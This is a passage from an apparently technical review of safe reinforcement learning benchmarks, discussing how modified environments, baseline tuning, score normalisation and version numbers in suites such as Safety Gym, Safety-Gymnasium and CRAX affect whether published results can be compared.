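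(average of A − average of B) ± t √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations between seeds and t is a factor that falls towards 1.96 as n grows. A reversal is well supported if the whole interval is above zero in one environment and below zero in the other.

Suppose both standard deviations are 4 and each algorithm has five seeds, which makes the margin about 5.8. If A leads by 8 in the default environment, the interval for its lead is 2.2 to 13.8, so A is probably better there. If A trails by 2 in the modified environment, the interval for its lead is −7.8 to 3.8, so either algorithm could be better. Confirming a deficit of 2 would take about 33 seeds per algorithm if the averages and standard deviations stayed the same.

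The same data can still show that the environment changed the size of the lead. The lead fell by 10, with a margin of error of about 7.6, so a change of zero is unlikely. This calculation is valid only if both environments measure return the same way, as they do when only the observation changes. It would not work for the two original Hopper versions, whose rewards have different scales.

The largest reversals are unlikely to be due to chance. FOCOPS's lead on Push and its tenfold deficit on Pathway are both too large for a margin of around 30% to explain. In the Hopper curves, which use 30 seeds, two algorithms went from matching SAC to earning nothing. Ray and colleagues used only three seeds per environment, but CPO exceeded the limit by far more than TRPO-Lagrangian with every robot. Their evidence for ranking TRPO-Lagrangian above PPO-Lagrangian on final cost is much weaker, because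 the averages are close and the order reverses on the Car robot.

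## Is it enough to rerun the baselines or normalise the scores?

The two usual ways to keep results comparable after modifying an environment are to rerun the existing algorithms in it as baselines and to divide every score by that of a reference agent. Rerunning the baselines makes a comparison valid inside the modified environment, as long as they are well tuned, but it does not show which algorithm is better in the default one. Normalising removes differences in the scale of the reward, but not differences in how much return an agent has to give up to stay within the cost limit.

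### The case for a custom environment

If every algorithm in a paper is run in the same modified environment, comparing them does not require scores from other papers. All the agents have the same observation, reward and cost rules, so differences in their scores cannot come from differences in the task. If the paper claims only that one algorithm beats another under the conditions it describes, results from the default environment are unnecessary.

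The defence is strongest when the modification is the subject of the research. Ray and colleagues invited such work when they released Safety Gym. They warn that their robot controls may not be the best and suggest that others design new ones, such as controls that use the same energy for every metre. They also propose studying whether an agent stays safe when it moves to a new task with the same safety requirements, and recommend the toolkit for building the new environments. Nobody can do either kind of research with the default tasks alone. Tomilin and colleagues departed from Safety-Gymnasium for a different reason. Their simulator is much faster, so they made the Goal and Push tasks harder to leave room for future methods, and they state that scores on these tasks are not comparable with published ones.

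Internal comparisons are most convincing when two algorithms differ in only one main part. Sikchi and colleagues tested safeLOOP on a simulated radio-controlled car that earns reward for driving around a circle at a set speed. They compared it with safePETS, which also plans with a learned model but lacks safeLOOP's estimate of the reward beyond the planned steps. SafeLOOP learned to drift safely around the circle and safePETS did not. An easily predicted observation should help both planners, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

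SafeDreamer's comparison with DreamerV3, the algorithm it extends, is similar. On the image versions of SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyPointPush1, Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as DreamerV3 at nearly zero cost. This is good evidence that their additions make the agent safer, and it does not depend on any published score.

### When the observation suits the new method

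The defence is weaker when the algorithms work differently. In the invented example of algorithms A and B, a paper that reran B with the modified observation would correctly report that A leads by 2 instead of 6. But it would still not show that B leads in the default environment.

SafeDreamer's vector tasks carry this risk because Huang and colleagues chose an observation to suit a learned model and then compared SafeDreamer with several model-free algorithms. Those algorithms benefit only if the new vector makes it easier to choose actions, whereas SafeDreamer can also benefit from better predictions and cost estimates.

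The comparison with MBPPO-Lag is less likely to have this problem, because that baseline also learns a model and Huang and colleagues cite its paper as a precedent for the modified observation. The modified observation may still help one of the two methods more, but there is less reason to expect it.

### SafeDreamer's baselines

Huang and colleagues write that all their Safety-Gymnasium experiments use "identical settings". The natural reading is that every algorithm received the same tasks and the same observations. The settings of the algorithms themselves differ, as their appendix shows for the vector tasks:

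| Setting | SafeDreamer | Model-free baselines | MBPPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 5 layers of 512 units | 4 layers of 512 units, originally 2 of 64 | 2 layers of 64 units |
| Cost limit | 0 | 2.0, originally 25 | 2.0 |
| Action repeat | 4 | Not listed | Not listed |

They enlarged the model-free networks to make the comparison with model-based algorithms fair. With the default 60 inputs and two actions, the policy grows from roughly 8,200 weights to 820,000. This addresses the objection that SafeDreamer might outperform the model-free algorithms just because its networks are bigger.

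Rerunning the baselines with larger networks does not show that they performed at their best. A larger network often needs different training settings, and Huang and colleagues report no run with the original network size, so the change could have raised or lowered the baselines' scores. They also left MBPPO-Lag's policy network small, so the objection about network size still applies to the baseline that the new observation was least likely to disadvantage.

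Lowering the cost limit also made sense, because a limit of 25 would have let the baselines earn extra reward by entering hazards, while SafeDreamer's target was zero cost. But the baselines' other settings mostly follow OmniSafe, the library that supplied their code, where the usual limit is 25.

The limit also affects how quickly a Lagrangian method recovers from early accidents. Under the simple update rule with step size η, a round with no cost lowers the weight by 25η at a limit of 25 but by 2η at a limit of 2.0, so the weight takes 12.5 times as long to fall. The baselines used Adam, an optimiser that rescales such steps, so the real ratio was probably different. Even so, a step size that works at 25 may keep the weight too high for too long at 2.0, leaving the agent safe but collecting little reward.

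Huang and colleagues saw roughly this pattern. They found that the model-free algorithms reduced their costs but struggled to earn more reward, and they attribute this to learning by trial and error without a world model. That may be right, but the low limit, the larger networks and the modified observation could also be causes, and the experiment did not vary any of them separately.

The methods also received different amounts of tuning. Huang and colleagues tried several cost limits, internal state sizes and weights for cost model errors in SafeDreamer, all on Goal tasks that also appear in their main results. They advise retuning four settings of its Lagrangian part for other tasks. Among the baselines, they mention a comparable search only for Sauté RL. Its cost discount factor had a substantial effect, and they chose 0.999 because it worked better. The same value led to a negative return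 in CRAX, so a setting that works in one environment may not work in another.

The vector results therefore support only the claim that SafeDreamer beat these versions of the baselines with this observation. Its advantage may well be larger than the effect of any of these problems, but the published runs aren't enough to show that.

### A cost limit taken from the new method

SafeLOOP and its baselines do not solve the same problem. For each possible plan, safeLOOP predicts the cost with several learned models and requires even the worst prediction to stay within a threshold d_0. In the notation used so far, Sikchi and colleagues write the constraint as

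max over models of (c_0 + γc_1 + … + γ^(H−1) c_(H−1)) ≤ d_0

where H is the number of planned steps. The baselines are CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and LBPO, an earlier method by the same three researchers. They limit the average cost of a whole episode. In general, no value of d_0 makes the two constraints equivalent, because one restricts the worst prediction for the next few steps and the other an average over 1,000 steps.

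Sikchi and colleagues used safeLOOP's own final cost as the baselines' limit, and the idea behind this is sensible. If two algorithms end with about the same cost, the one with the higher return has found the better compromise between reward and safety, whatever constraint it used.

When the cost limit is set to safeLOOP's own result, safeLOOP satisfies it by definition and only the baselines can fail. The comparison also covers only the cost level at which safeLOOP happens to operate. At a limit of 25, the baselines could use the larger allowance to earn more reward, while safeLOOP would still target zero cost. The choice of limit may also disadvantage safeLOOP, which does not try to use up an allowance. Running each baseline at several limits would show whether safeLOOP earns more reward than the baselines at every cost near its own.

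For fairness, Sikchi and colleagues also started every policy and learned model from random weights instead of a safe initial policy. This treats all the algorithms equally, but it would put methods that rely on a safe start at a disadvantage.

### How much one setting can matter

CRAX measures unusually clearly how much tuning affects a baseline. Tomilin and colleagues took most of their settings from Brax, a simulation library whose defaults were meant for robots that walk without a cost limit. They then varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds for each value.

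One of these settings was PPO's clip value. At each update, PPO computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. With a clip value of 0.3, moving this ratio further outside 0.7 to 1.3 doesn't improve the objective. A value of 0.1 narrows the range to 0.9 to 1.1, so each update tends to change the policy less. PPO-Lagrangian and P3O use the clip value, but FOCOPS does not.

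Another was the entropy coefficient, which rewards the policy for varying its actions and so encourages exploration. The table gives returns on level 1 of Point Push after 300 million steps, with costs in brackets.

| Setting changed | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 (24.6) | 34.0 (25.3) | 50.3 (24.2) |
| Clip value from 0.3 to 0.2 | 74.7 (25.1) | 66.7 (25.4) | Not used |
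| Clip value from 0.3 to 0.1 | 81.2 (24.9) | 82.1 (25.9) | Not used |
| Entropy coefficient from 0.005 to 0 | 4.7 (24.6) | 9.8 (24.6) | 53.5 (26.4) |
| Entropy coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 | 70.1 (25.0) | 74.5 (25.7) | 29.3 (24.8) |
| Learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 | 51.4 (25.1) | 60.2 (25.3) | 47.7 (24.9) |

Lowering the clip value to 0.1 turns FOCOPS's two-to-one lead over PPO-Lagrangian into a clear deficit. A paper could have reported either algorithm as the clear winner without changing the environment or making a coding error.

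Using the same settings for every algorithm does not guarantee a fair comparison either, as the entropy results show. FOCOPS leads PPO-Lagrangian by 25.0 points at an entropy setting of 0.005, but PPO-Lagrangian leads by 40.8 at 0.02, because the higher value helps it and hurts FOCOPS.

It would also be unfair to compare a tuned PPO-Lagrangian with an untuned FOCOPS. FOCOPS has its own setting for how close each new policy must stay to the old one. In a separate sweep of 500 million steps, loosening it raised FOCOPS's return on Push from 52.8 to 71.2. That is still below PPO-Lagrangian's 81.2, but the runs differed in length and had only three seeds each, and results on Push vary a lot between seeds. The sweeps don't establish which algorithm is better on Push after equal tuning.

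The clip value had a similar effect on Reach, where lowering it to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 38.0 to 108.7, close to FOCOPS's 112.9. On Point Goal, the same change raised the return only from 33.9 to 37.2. A researcher who tuned a baseline on Goal alone could reasonably conclude that the clip value hardly matters and then use a very poor one on Push.

Tuning only the part of the algorithm that handles safety would also have missed most of the gain. When Tomilin and colleagues varied how fast PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its weight on cost, its return on Push ranged only from 23.7 to 39.4. The cost stayed close to 25 in nearly all of these runs, so checking it would not have revealed that the baseline was badly tuned.

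### Checking a baseline from outside

In a default environment, readers can spot a weak baseline by comparing its score with published ones. If a paper reports that PPO-Lagrangian scored 5 where several other papers report about 15 under the same conditions, something is probably wrong with the run. In a modified environment, the paper's own run is often the only one, so a poor score could mean that the algorithm is weak, the settings are bad or the task is hard.

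Sikchi and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind outside safe reinforcement learning. They used the original code for Claw-v1, a manipulation task, and noticed that its rewards were on a different scale from those in the paper that introduced the task. They could see the mismatch only because the earlier paper had published results under the same task name. Someone who had built a new version of the task with new rewards could not have made this comparison.

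The same paper shows that a shared task can save researchers from rerunning a baseline. For their tests on recorded data, Sikchi and colleagues used D4RL, a standard collection of datasets, and copied the scores of one baseline, MBOP, from its original paper. For Safety Gym, where they had changed the observation, they ran the baselines themselves.

Releasing the code helps, because others can rerun the baselines with better settings. But this takes far more effort than reading a published table, and a sceptical reader may have to tune several algorithms to learn whether the original comparison was fair. An easier check is to also run one baseline in a default environment, as Yu and colleagues did with their safety editor on PointGoal1 and Tomilin and colleagues did with PPO-Lagrangian on Ant Velocity. If the result agrees with published ones, the implementation is probably sound, although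 its settings may still be wrong for the modified task.

### What normalisation does

A normalised score expresses a result relative to a reference, much as a percentage does. Ray and colleagues use PPO without any constraint, trained in the same environment, as the reference agent. For a policy π they calculate

normalised return = J_r(π) / J_r(ref)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c(π) − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c(ref) − d)

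normalised cost rate = ρ(π) / ρ(ref)

where "ref" is the reference agent, d is the cost limit and ρ is the cost rate over the whole of training. They average the reference's return and cost over the last five rounds of training to reduce noise, and take its cost rate from the end of the last round.

Suppose the reference has a return of 25, a cost of 60 and a cost rate of 0.07, and the cost limit is 25. A policy with a return of 10, a cost of 32 and a cost rate of 0.035 has a normalised return of 10/25 = 0.4. The policy exceeds the cost limit by 7 and the reference exceeds it by 35, so the policy's normalised violation is 7/35 = 0.2. Its normalised cost rate is 0.035/0.07 = 0.5.

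Ray and colleagues needed these ratios to average results over 18 environments whose returns differ in size. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the returns of both agents grow tenfold and the ratio stays at 0.4. Adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio. A bonus of 1 for each of the 1,000 steps raises the returns from 10 and 25 to 1,010 and 1,025, and the ratio rises to 0.985 although neither agent behaves differently. Some walking tasks give such a bonus for staying upright.

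Research on offline safe reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from recorded data, commonly uses another scheme:

normalised return = (J_r(π) − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = J_c(π) / d

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns among the recorded episodes for the task. Subtracting R_min cancels a constant bonus if all episodes have the same length. Costs are normalised by dividing them by the cost limit, so a policy is safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. The 2026 paper on offline learning discussed earlier uses this method. When the limit is 0, the formula needs a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero.

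### Why the price of safety remains

Neither scheme can correct for a sensor that increases the reward an agent must give up to be safe. In the example with 100 gates, an agent that ignores cost earns a reward of 100 with any sensor, because both lanes give the same reward. The table uses that agent as the reference and applies the first scheme at a cost limit of 2.

| | Exact sensor | Sensor right 80% of the time |
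|---|---|---|
| Return of the reference agent | 100 | 100 |
| Best return within the limit | 100 | 10 |
| Normalised return | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Normalised violation | 0 | 0 |

Both agents are optimal, but a reader who compared the normalised scores from two papers would conclude that one algorithm was ten times as good as the other. The reference does not correct for this because it never gives up reward for safety, so its return stays the same when safety requires giving up more reward. The offline formula gives the same 1.0 and 0.1 if the recorded episodes range from agents that wait at every gate to agents that pass them all.

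CRAX shows the same pattern in a real task. Level 2 of Point Circle shrinks the area that the robot has to stay in and adds a hazard. PPO ignores both changes, and CRAX reports almost the same return for it on the two levels, 127.0 and 127.2. CRPO, which optimises reward while the cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise, fell from 114.5 to 88.4 while staying just inside the limit. Its return normalised by PPO's therefore drops from 0.90 to 0.69. The best possible safe return is unknown on both levels, so the drop may partly reflect worse learning, but normalising by PPO's return cannot show how much, because that return barely changes.

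SafeDreamer's results in two driving tasks differ in the same way. In Car-Racing, its return was 98% of DreamerV3's. Huang and colleagues report that in FormulaOne, a track with barriers, its return was only 79% of DreamerV3's (25.3 against 32.2), and that it reduced the cost from 56 to 0.4. Avoiding barriers may require a larger detour or a slower lap than avoiding skids does, so the lower percentage does not mean that SafeDreamer performed worse in FormulaOne.

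### Choosing the reference

The ideal reference would be the highest return that any policy can achieve within the cost limit. Both agents in the gate example would then score 1.0. This value is unknown for most real tasks, so Tomilin and colleagues use a substitute when they measure how quickly algorithms learn. They divide by the highest final return among the algorithms they compare, other than unconstrained PPO. If PPO were included, they explain, all the safe algorithms would score close to zero on tasks where acting safely greatly reduces the return.

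The substitute depends on which algorithms are in the comparison and how well they are tuned. In the Push sweep, FOCOPS has the highest return with the original settings, so dividing the final returns in this way gives it a score of 1.0. If the comparison includes PPO-Lagrangian with the lower clip value, FOCOPS's score falls to 50.3/81.2 = 0.62, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Unconstrained PPO is not a reliable upper bound on return either. On level 2 of Point Goal in CRAX, PPO earned 30.0 while FOCOPS earned 73.3 within the cost limit, a normalised return of 2.4. This result would also strongly affect an average over several tasks, mostly because PPO did badly. Dividing by a reference score therefore brings back the tuning problem, since better settings for PPO would lower every other algorithm's normalised return.

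The formula for violations fails when the reference agent is already safe, as on level 1 of Humanoid Height, where PPO stays within the limit of 25 and the denominator becomes 10⁻⁶. A policy with a cost of 26 would then have a normalised violation of one million, which would dominate any average. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this by dividing the excess by the limit itself, but then an excess of 5 counts as 0.2 at a limit of 25 and as 2.5 at a limit of 2.

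Normalising scores corrects for scale only if the reference agent ran in the same environment as the others. Huang and colleagues normalise their image results "following" the 2019 method but do not say which agent's results they divided by. PPO's published Safety Gym figures come from an agent that used lidar in an earlier version of the tasks, so dividing by them would again mix two environments.

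## Do shared benchmark suites and version numbers keep results comparable?

Version numbers protect results against changes that a benchmark's maintainers make to a task, but not against changes that users make. They also do not carry over when the field moves to a new suite, as it largely has from Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium. The paper that introduced Safety-Gymnasium does not test whether tasks shared by the two suites give the same scores in both. CRAX includes such a test against Safety-Gymnasium, but for only one task.

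### What a version number covers

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes a toolkit that gives many reinforcement learning tasks the same programming interface, with a website where researchers could post their scores. Scores from before and after a change to a task would not be comparable, so Brockman and colleagues guaranteed that they would raise a task's version number whenever they changed it. They give the example of CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. If the task's behaviour changes, its name goes from CartPole-v0 to CartPole-v1, so readers can tell that an old score belongs to the old task.

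A new version number shows that the environment changed, but not what changed or by how much. It also applies only to the environment, because Gym left the design of the agent to its users. Brockman and colleagues asked users to document the agent in a write-up with the algorithm, its parameters and a link to the code.

### What the number misses

According to the *Safety-Gymnasium* README, a user can create the level 1 Goal task under the name SafetyPointGoal1-v0 and then put any number of wrappers around it. The name stays the same even if a wrapper changes the task by altering the observation or repeating each action.

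Wrappers pose a particular risk of miscounting the cost. Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost as a separate value, but wrappers for Gymnasium, Gym's successor, are not designed to handle one. The README's sample code therefore moves the cost into a dictionary of extra information, applies the wrappers, and moves it back out. A wrapper from ordinary reinforcement learning might add up the rewards of repeated steps but return only the last step's dictionary. The recorded cost would then cover only the last step of each action, which is the error described earlier for action repeat.

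Settings are just as easy to change. The README's example of a custom task shortens the episode to 500 steps and sets the lidar's range to 6 metres, twice the usual range, with one line of code for each. A careful user would register this as a new task with a new name. But if someone edits a local copy of the official task instead, the edited task still loads as SafetyPointGoal1-v0.

The underlying software can change too. Safety-Gymnasium requires exactly version 2.3.0 of MuJoCo and 0.26.3 of Gymnasium, so everyone who follows the installation instructions gets the same physics. But fixed requirements become outdated. The README rules out Python 3.11 because pygame, another required package, is incompatible with it. A user who relaxes the requirements to install the suite on a newer computer may run a different simulator under the old task name. The effect on scores may be tiny, but readers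 can't tell from the task name that the simulator might differ.

The package also has release numbers, separate from the task versions. Releases 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 updated the tasks that use camera images and those that run on Isaac Gym, a simulator for graphics processors. The developers did not upload these releases to PyPI, the index Python's standard installer uses, because the files were too large. According to the README, users have to download the latest environments from GitHub, so those who use the standard installer get older ones.

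The README still lists a camera task as SafetyFormulaOne1-v0. Zero is the lowest version number, so the developers cannot have raised it for the update. They do not explain what changed, and the update may have only altered the scenery or added new tasks. Even so, a FormulaOne score like the one Huang and colleagues reported for SafeDreamer is hard to compare with others without the release number. The README's download link also leads to the current code rather than a fixed release, so two laboratories that follow the same instructions a year apart may get different environments.

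### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym controlled the MuJoCo simulator through a Python package called mujoco-py. Support for mujoco-py ended after 2021, and Safety Gym became difficult to install because it needed particular compiler versions and conflicted with other packages. Safety-Gymnasium replaced mujoco-py with MuJoCo's own Python interface.

*Safety-Gymnasium* also changed the robots. It keeps Point, Car and Doggo and adds a racing car and a four-legged Ant, but the developers adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating too much. This changes the dynamics of every Goal, Button and Push task with either robot, the tasks researchers would most want to compare with older results. The paper does not give the old and new values or test their effect on scores.

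The new suite adds multi-agent tasks and tasks that require running within a speed limit or circling inside a boundary. For camera input, it adds depth images and more realistic scenes, such as construction sites and racetracks.

The cost rule may have changed as well. The developers criticise Safety Gym's default cost of 0 or 1 because it is the same for a light touch on a vase as for a hard collision, and doesn't show when a robot has broken two rules at once. They don't state in the paper which rule the new suite uses by default, so a reader has to check the code before comparing costs.

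The task names did change, from Safexp-PointGoal1-v0 to SafetyPointGoal1-v0, in the spirit of Gym's rule. The distinction disappears when authors shorten the names. Yu and colleagues wrote "PointGoal1" for the Safety Gym task, and the Safety-Gymnasium paper uses the same label in its tables for the new task.

The paper says loosely that the new suite "inherits and expands" the settings of some Safety Gym tasks. It does not list any tasks that should produce the same scores, and it reports no experiment that ran the same algorithm in both suites.

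The developers compared the algorithms in their own library, SafePO, with OpenAI's earlier implementations of the same algorithms on ten tasks, which allows a rough check. The table below sets their results for PointGoal1 beside the published Safety Gym returns that Yu and colleagues cited. Costs are in brackets where available, and both Safety Gym results were within the cost limit of 25.

| Algorithm | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium, OpenAI's code | Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO |
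|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | about 17 | 17.1 (23.5) | 19.0 (22.9) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | about 13 | 17.4 (19.3) | 12.5 (37.6) |

The middle column shows returns and costs converted back from normalised scores. The conversion assumes that OpenAI's code ran in the new suite and that all returns were divided by the same PPO result.

TRPO-Lagrangian earned about the same in both suites with OpenAI's code, as expected if the tasks matched. PPO-Lagrangian earned about 4 points more in the new suite, but changing the code within that suite lowered its return by 5 points and pushed its cost over the limit. We can't tell from these figures whether the new robot parameters matter. A proper test would run one unchanged program in both suites, with enough seeds to detect a difference of a few points.

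### Suites with other tasks

Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, tried to make results comparable by collecting tasks from several earlier papers in one code base. Gronauer complained that many papers tested their methods only on a tailored set of environments. The suite combines four robots with four tasks, for 16 environments. It uses the free PyBullet physics engine because MuJoCo was proprietary when the project started. By the time the report appeared, DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the source code, which removed most of the original reason for a separate suite.

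Bullet-Safety-Gym has a common interface and provides ready-made rewards and costs, but users can freely change the robots, the tasks, and the number and movement of obstacles. Its task names are also easy to confuse with Safety-Gymnasium's. Bullet-Safety-Gym has SafetyCarCircle-v0, while Safety-Gymnasium's naming pattern gives SafetyCarCircle1-v0 for its own Circle task. The two tasks use different physics engines and different cars. Bullet-Safety-Gym's car has four wheels, while Safety-Gymnasium's has two driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back.

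Safe-control-gym, another suite built on PyBullet, leaves more of the setup to the user. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, a configuration sets the constraints and can add disturbances to a robot's inputs, state and inertia. Two papers that use the same task can therefore test very different things, and readers need each paper's configuration to know what it tested.

Readers are less likely to mistakenly compare scores from HASARD or SafeOR-Gym with those from Safety Gym, where a robot moves among hazards. HASARD's tasks take place in the Doom game engine, and SafeOR-Gym's are operations research problems.

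### How closely CRAX matches Safety-Gymnasium

CRAX has eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels. Tomilin and colleagues wanted most existing methods to be able to learn the lowest level and the highest to leave room for better methods. Four of the tasks (Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity) are derived from Safety-Gymnasium. The other four are new and add constraints on a robot's height and on which feet may touch the ground.

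Tomilin and colleagues did not try to copy the older navigation tasks exactly. Their versions of Goal and Push have more goals, denser hazards of different shapes and sizes, and walls around the arena. In the higher levels of Push, the goal also moves. Because of these changes, they warn against comparing scores on these tasks with published ones.

Without that warning, a reader could easily conclude from the published scores that CRAX's version of PPO-Lagrangian is much better than Safety-Gymnasium's. On level 1 of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9 in CRAX, compared with a return of 12.5 and a cost of 37.6 on the task of the same name in the Safety-Gymnasium paper. PPO, which ignores cost, also has a higher return in CRAX (36.6, compared with 26.3), so part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. The implementations and training settings differ as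 well.

Velocity was better suited to a direct comparison because it needs only a standard robot model and a speed limit. In the Ant Velocity test described earlier, PPO-Lagrangian reached a return near 3,000 in both suites, but the return levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium.

Tomilin and colleagues first had to alter the CRAX task, which normally runs for 2,000 steps per episode and whose rewards CRAX multiplies by 0.1 for training. They cut the episodes to 1,000 steps and turned off the scaling to put the returns on the same scale. Other differences between the two implementations remained, so they call the test a sanity check and do not claim that the suites are equivalent step for step.

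The matching final returns are weaker evidence than they look. In Velocity, a robot earns more reward by running faster, but a safe robot must stay under the speed limit, so any competent safe policy should end up with a similar return. In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, seven of the eight safe algorithms finished with returns between 3,071 and 3,297 on Ant Velocity, while unconstrained PPO reached 5,900. Since seven different algorithms had returns within about 7% of each other, two versions of one algorithm could match as closely despite modest differences in the physics.

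The result suggests that the reward, the robot and the speed limit are roughly the same in both suites, and a serious mistake in any of them would probably have shown up. It provides little information about learning speed, which differed by almost a factor of two between the suites. It also applies only to the adjusted task. A CRAX score from the normal 2,000-step episodes is not comparable with a Safety-Gymnasium score, even for the same robot and speed limit.

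### What a new suite gains and costs

New suites have advantages over old ones. CRAX's peak simulation speed is 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, depending on the task. Its hardest tasks also expose failures that an easy benchmark would hide. In level 3 of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. The five algorithms that stayed within the cost limit earned rewards of at most 0.1, which means the robot hardly moved. The other three earned between 15.6 and 17.5, but their costs were above 100.

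The need for harder tasks is a weaker reason to start a new suite, because Safety-Gymnasium had unsolved tasks from the start. In the 2023 results for level 2 of Goal with the four-legged Doggo, PPO scored 42.0, but none of the eight safe algorithms scored more than 0.28. Unless newer methods have done better since then, that task can still distinguish a good algorithm from a poor one.

Each new suite also spreads results across more benchmarks. A researcher who reads that one method did well in Safety Gym and another did well in CRAX cannot tell which is better, even if both papers call the task Point Goal. Developers reduce this problem by running existing algorithms in their new suite. The Safety-Gymnasium paper came with 16 algorithms and CRAX with seven safe RL algorithms. But any other method has no score in the new suite until someone reimplements it, and the new implementation may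 perform quite differently from the original. In the Safety-Gymnasium comparison on PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.72 of PPO's return with SafePO, 0.65 with OpenAI's code and 0.33 with Gronauer's library.

CRAX could have linked its results to Safety-Gymnasium's by including a level with the original layout alongside its harder ones. An exact copy may not be possible for every task, since MJX does not support some of the collision types in ordinary MuJoCo. But even an approximate copy would have allowed a test on navigation, where hazards and lidar matter, instead of only on a task without either.

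### Maintenance and use

Safety-Gymnasium is still the main shared suite. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues called it the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control, and recent papers such as *SPoRt* (2025) and *SteinGate* (2026) use it. Safety Gym, by contrast, depends on a version of mujoco-py from October 2019.

Work on Safety-Gymnasium itself had slowed by 2025. Its Ecosyste.ms page shows that in the year up to about September 2025, users opened nine issues and five pull requests (proposed code changes), and the maintainers accepted two of the pull requests. The latest recorded code upload was before June 2025, but the page doesn't cover work after September. The suite had 718 downloads from PyPI in one month of that summer, not counting newer releases downloaded from GitHub. These figures are too old to show whether anyone is actively maintaining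 the suite in late 2026.

Slow development partly helps comparability, because a task that nobody edits stays the same. But the packages Safety-Gymnasium requires will become outdated, as Safety Gym's did. If the maintainers do not update them, users will have to patch the suite themselves, and their local versions will all load the task under the same name, SafetyPointGoal1-v0.

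## What should a paper report about its environment?

A paper that uses a modified environment should give the environment its own name, list in the main text every way it differs from a stated version of the default, and include results from both. Readers depend on the paper for this information because a task's name and version number can stay the same when a user changes the task. None of the reporting norms proposed for reinforcement learning or for machine learning in general seems to deal directly with modified observations, although a brief search could have missed one. The three metrics that Ray and colleagues wrote for safe reinforcement learning describe the results, not the environment. The recommendations below are therefore inferences from the cases and experiments discussed so far, not an established standard.

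### Existing norms

The most detailed rules come from research on Atari games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) examined a benchmark of dozens of Atari 2600 games that hundreds of papers had used with many different procedures. Authors often ignored these differences when they compared scores, partly because rerunning older algorithms under matching conditions took a lot of computing time. Machado and colleagues therefore proposed a single standard procedure and published benchmark results under it, so that later researchers could compare their methods without rerunning the older ones.

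Several of their rules concern choices that also arise in safe reinforcement learning.

| Choice | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| End of an episode | When the game is over, not when the player loses a life | Relies less on knowledge of a particular game |
| Tuning | Choose settings on some games and test on others | Shows whether a method works on tasks it was not tuned for |
| Amount of training | Count frames, including skipped ones | Episodes differ in length, and better agents often get longer ones |
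| Randomness | "Sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action | Stops an agent from succeeding with a memorised sequence |

Frame skipping is the Atari equivalent of action repeat, and Machado and colleagues found that papers did not report it consistently. They also describe researchers who ended training episodes when the player lost a life but let evaluation episodes run for the whole game. This changed how the agent learned but not what its final score measured.

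Other proposals apply to reinforcement learning in general. After their Hopper experiment, Voelcker and colleagues called on researchers to justify their choice of benchmark and discuss how it affects the design of their algorithms. They define a benchmark as a software library or dataset with guidelines for its standard use. By that definition, a Safety Gym task with new sensors is arguably no longer the same benchmark, even though most of the software is unchanged.

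One proposal is to compare fully specified algorithms, which leave no settings for the user to choose. If an algorithm needs tuning, the tuning procedure has to be part of its definition. This would stop researchers from quietly tuning a new method more thoroughly than its baselines. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, credit the idea to an earlier paper and to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to experiments by Patterson and colleagues.

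Conferences have rules that apply to all of machine learning. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes a programme that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced in 2019. It consisted of a code submission policy, a challenge to reproduce published results, and a checklist for authors.

In the NeurIPS checklist at the end of the safety editor paper, Yu and colleagues confirm that they provided code, specified the training details, reported error bars and cited the creators of the software they used. The checklist has no question about changes to a benchmark task, so authors could replace a sensor, describe the replacement only in an appendix, and still truthfully answer yes to every question about their experiments.

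### What to state

A paper should give a modified environment a new name because readers often match results by task name. Sikchi and colleagues, for example, kept the name PointGoal1 although they changed the observation. A name such as PointGoal1-Coordinates would be easy to adopt and would discourage readers from comparing the score with results from the default environment.

The name shows only that something changed, so the main text should also list every change. Readers may assume that a partial list is complete. The main text of the safety editor paper describes two customisations, both to the lidar. The appendix adds that an episode ends when the robot achieves the goal, but doesn't mention that this is a change. In the default task, the goal moves and the episode continues. The safety editor's return of about 27 on the default PointGoal1 probably represents around a dozen goals,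 whereas an episode of the customised task can include only one. The appendix also describes a cost for contact with any obstacle. As written, this would include the vase, which has no cost on level 1 of the default task.

The list of changes has to be relative to a specific version of the default environment, including the software release, and should state that everything else is unchanged. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether an unlisted setting is still at its default or was changed and left out by mistake.

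Releasing the code lets readers check anything the description leaves unclear, such as the contents of SafeDreamer's observation vector. The release should include the modified environment and its wrappers as well as the algorithm, with a link to a specific version of each.

A paper should report its cost limit, its action repeat and how it adds up costs, because readers need all three to interpret a reported cost. One sentence can cover them: "The cost limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode without discounting, each action lasts five steps, and we add up the costs of those steps." Without this information, readers could mistake an agent for a safe one when its wrapper dropped most of its costs. The paper should also state whether training steps are simulator steps or decisions, because at an action repeat of 5, a million decisions take five million simulator steps.

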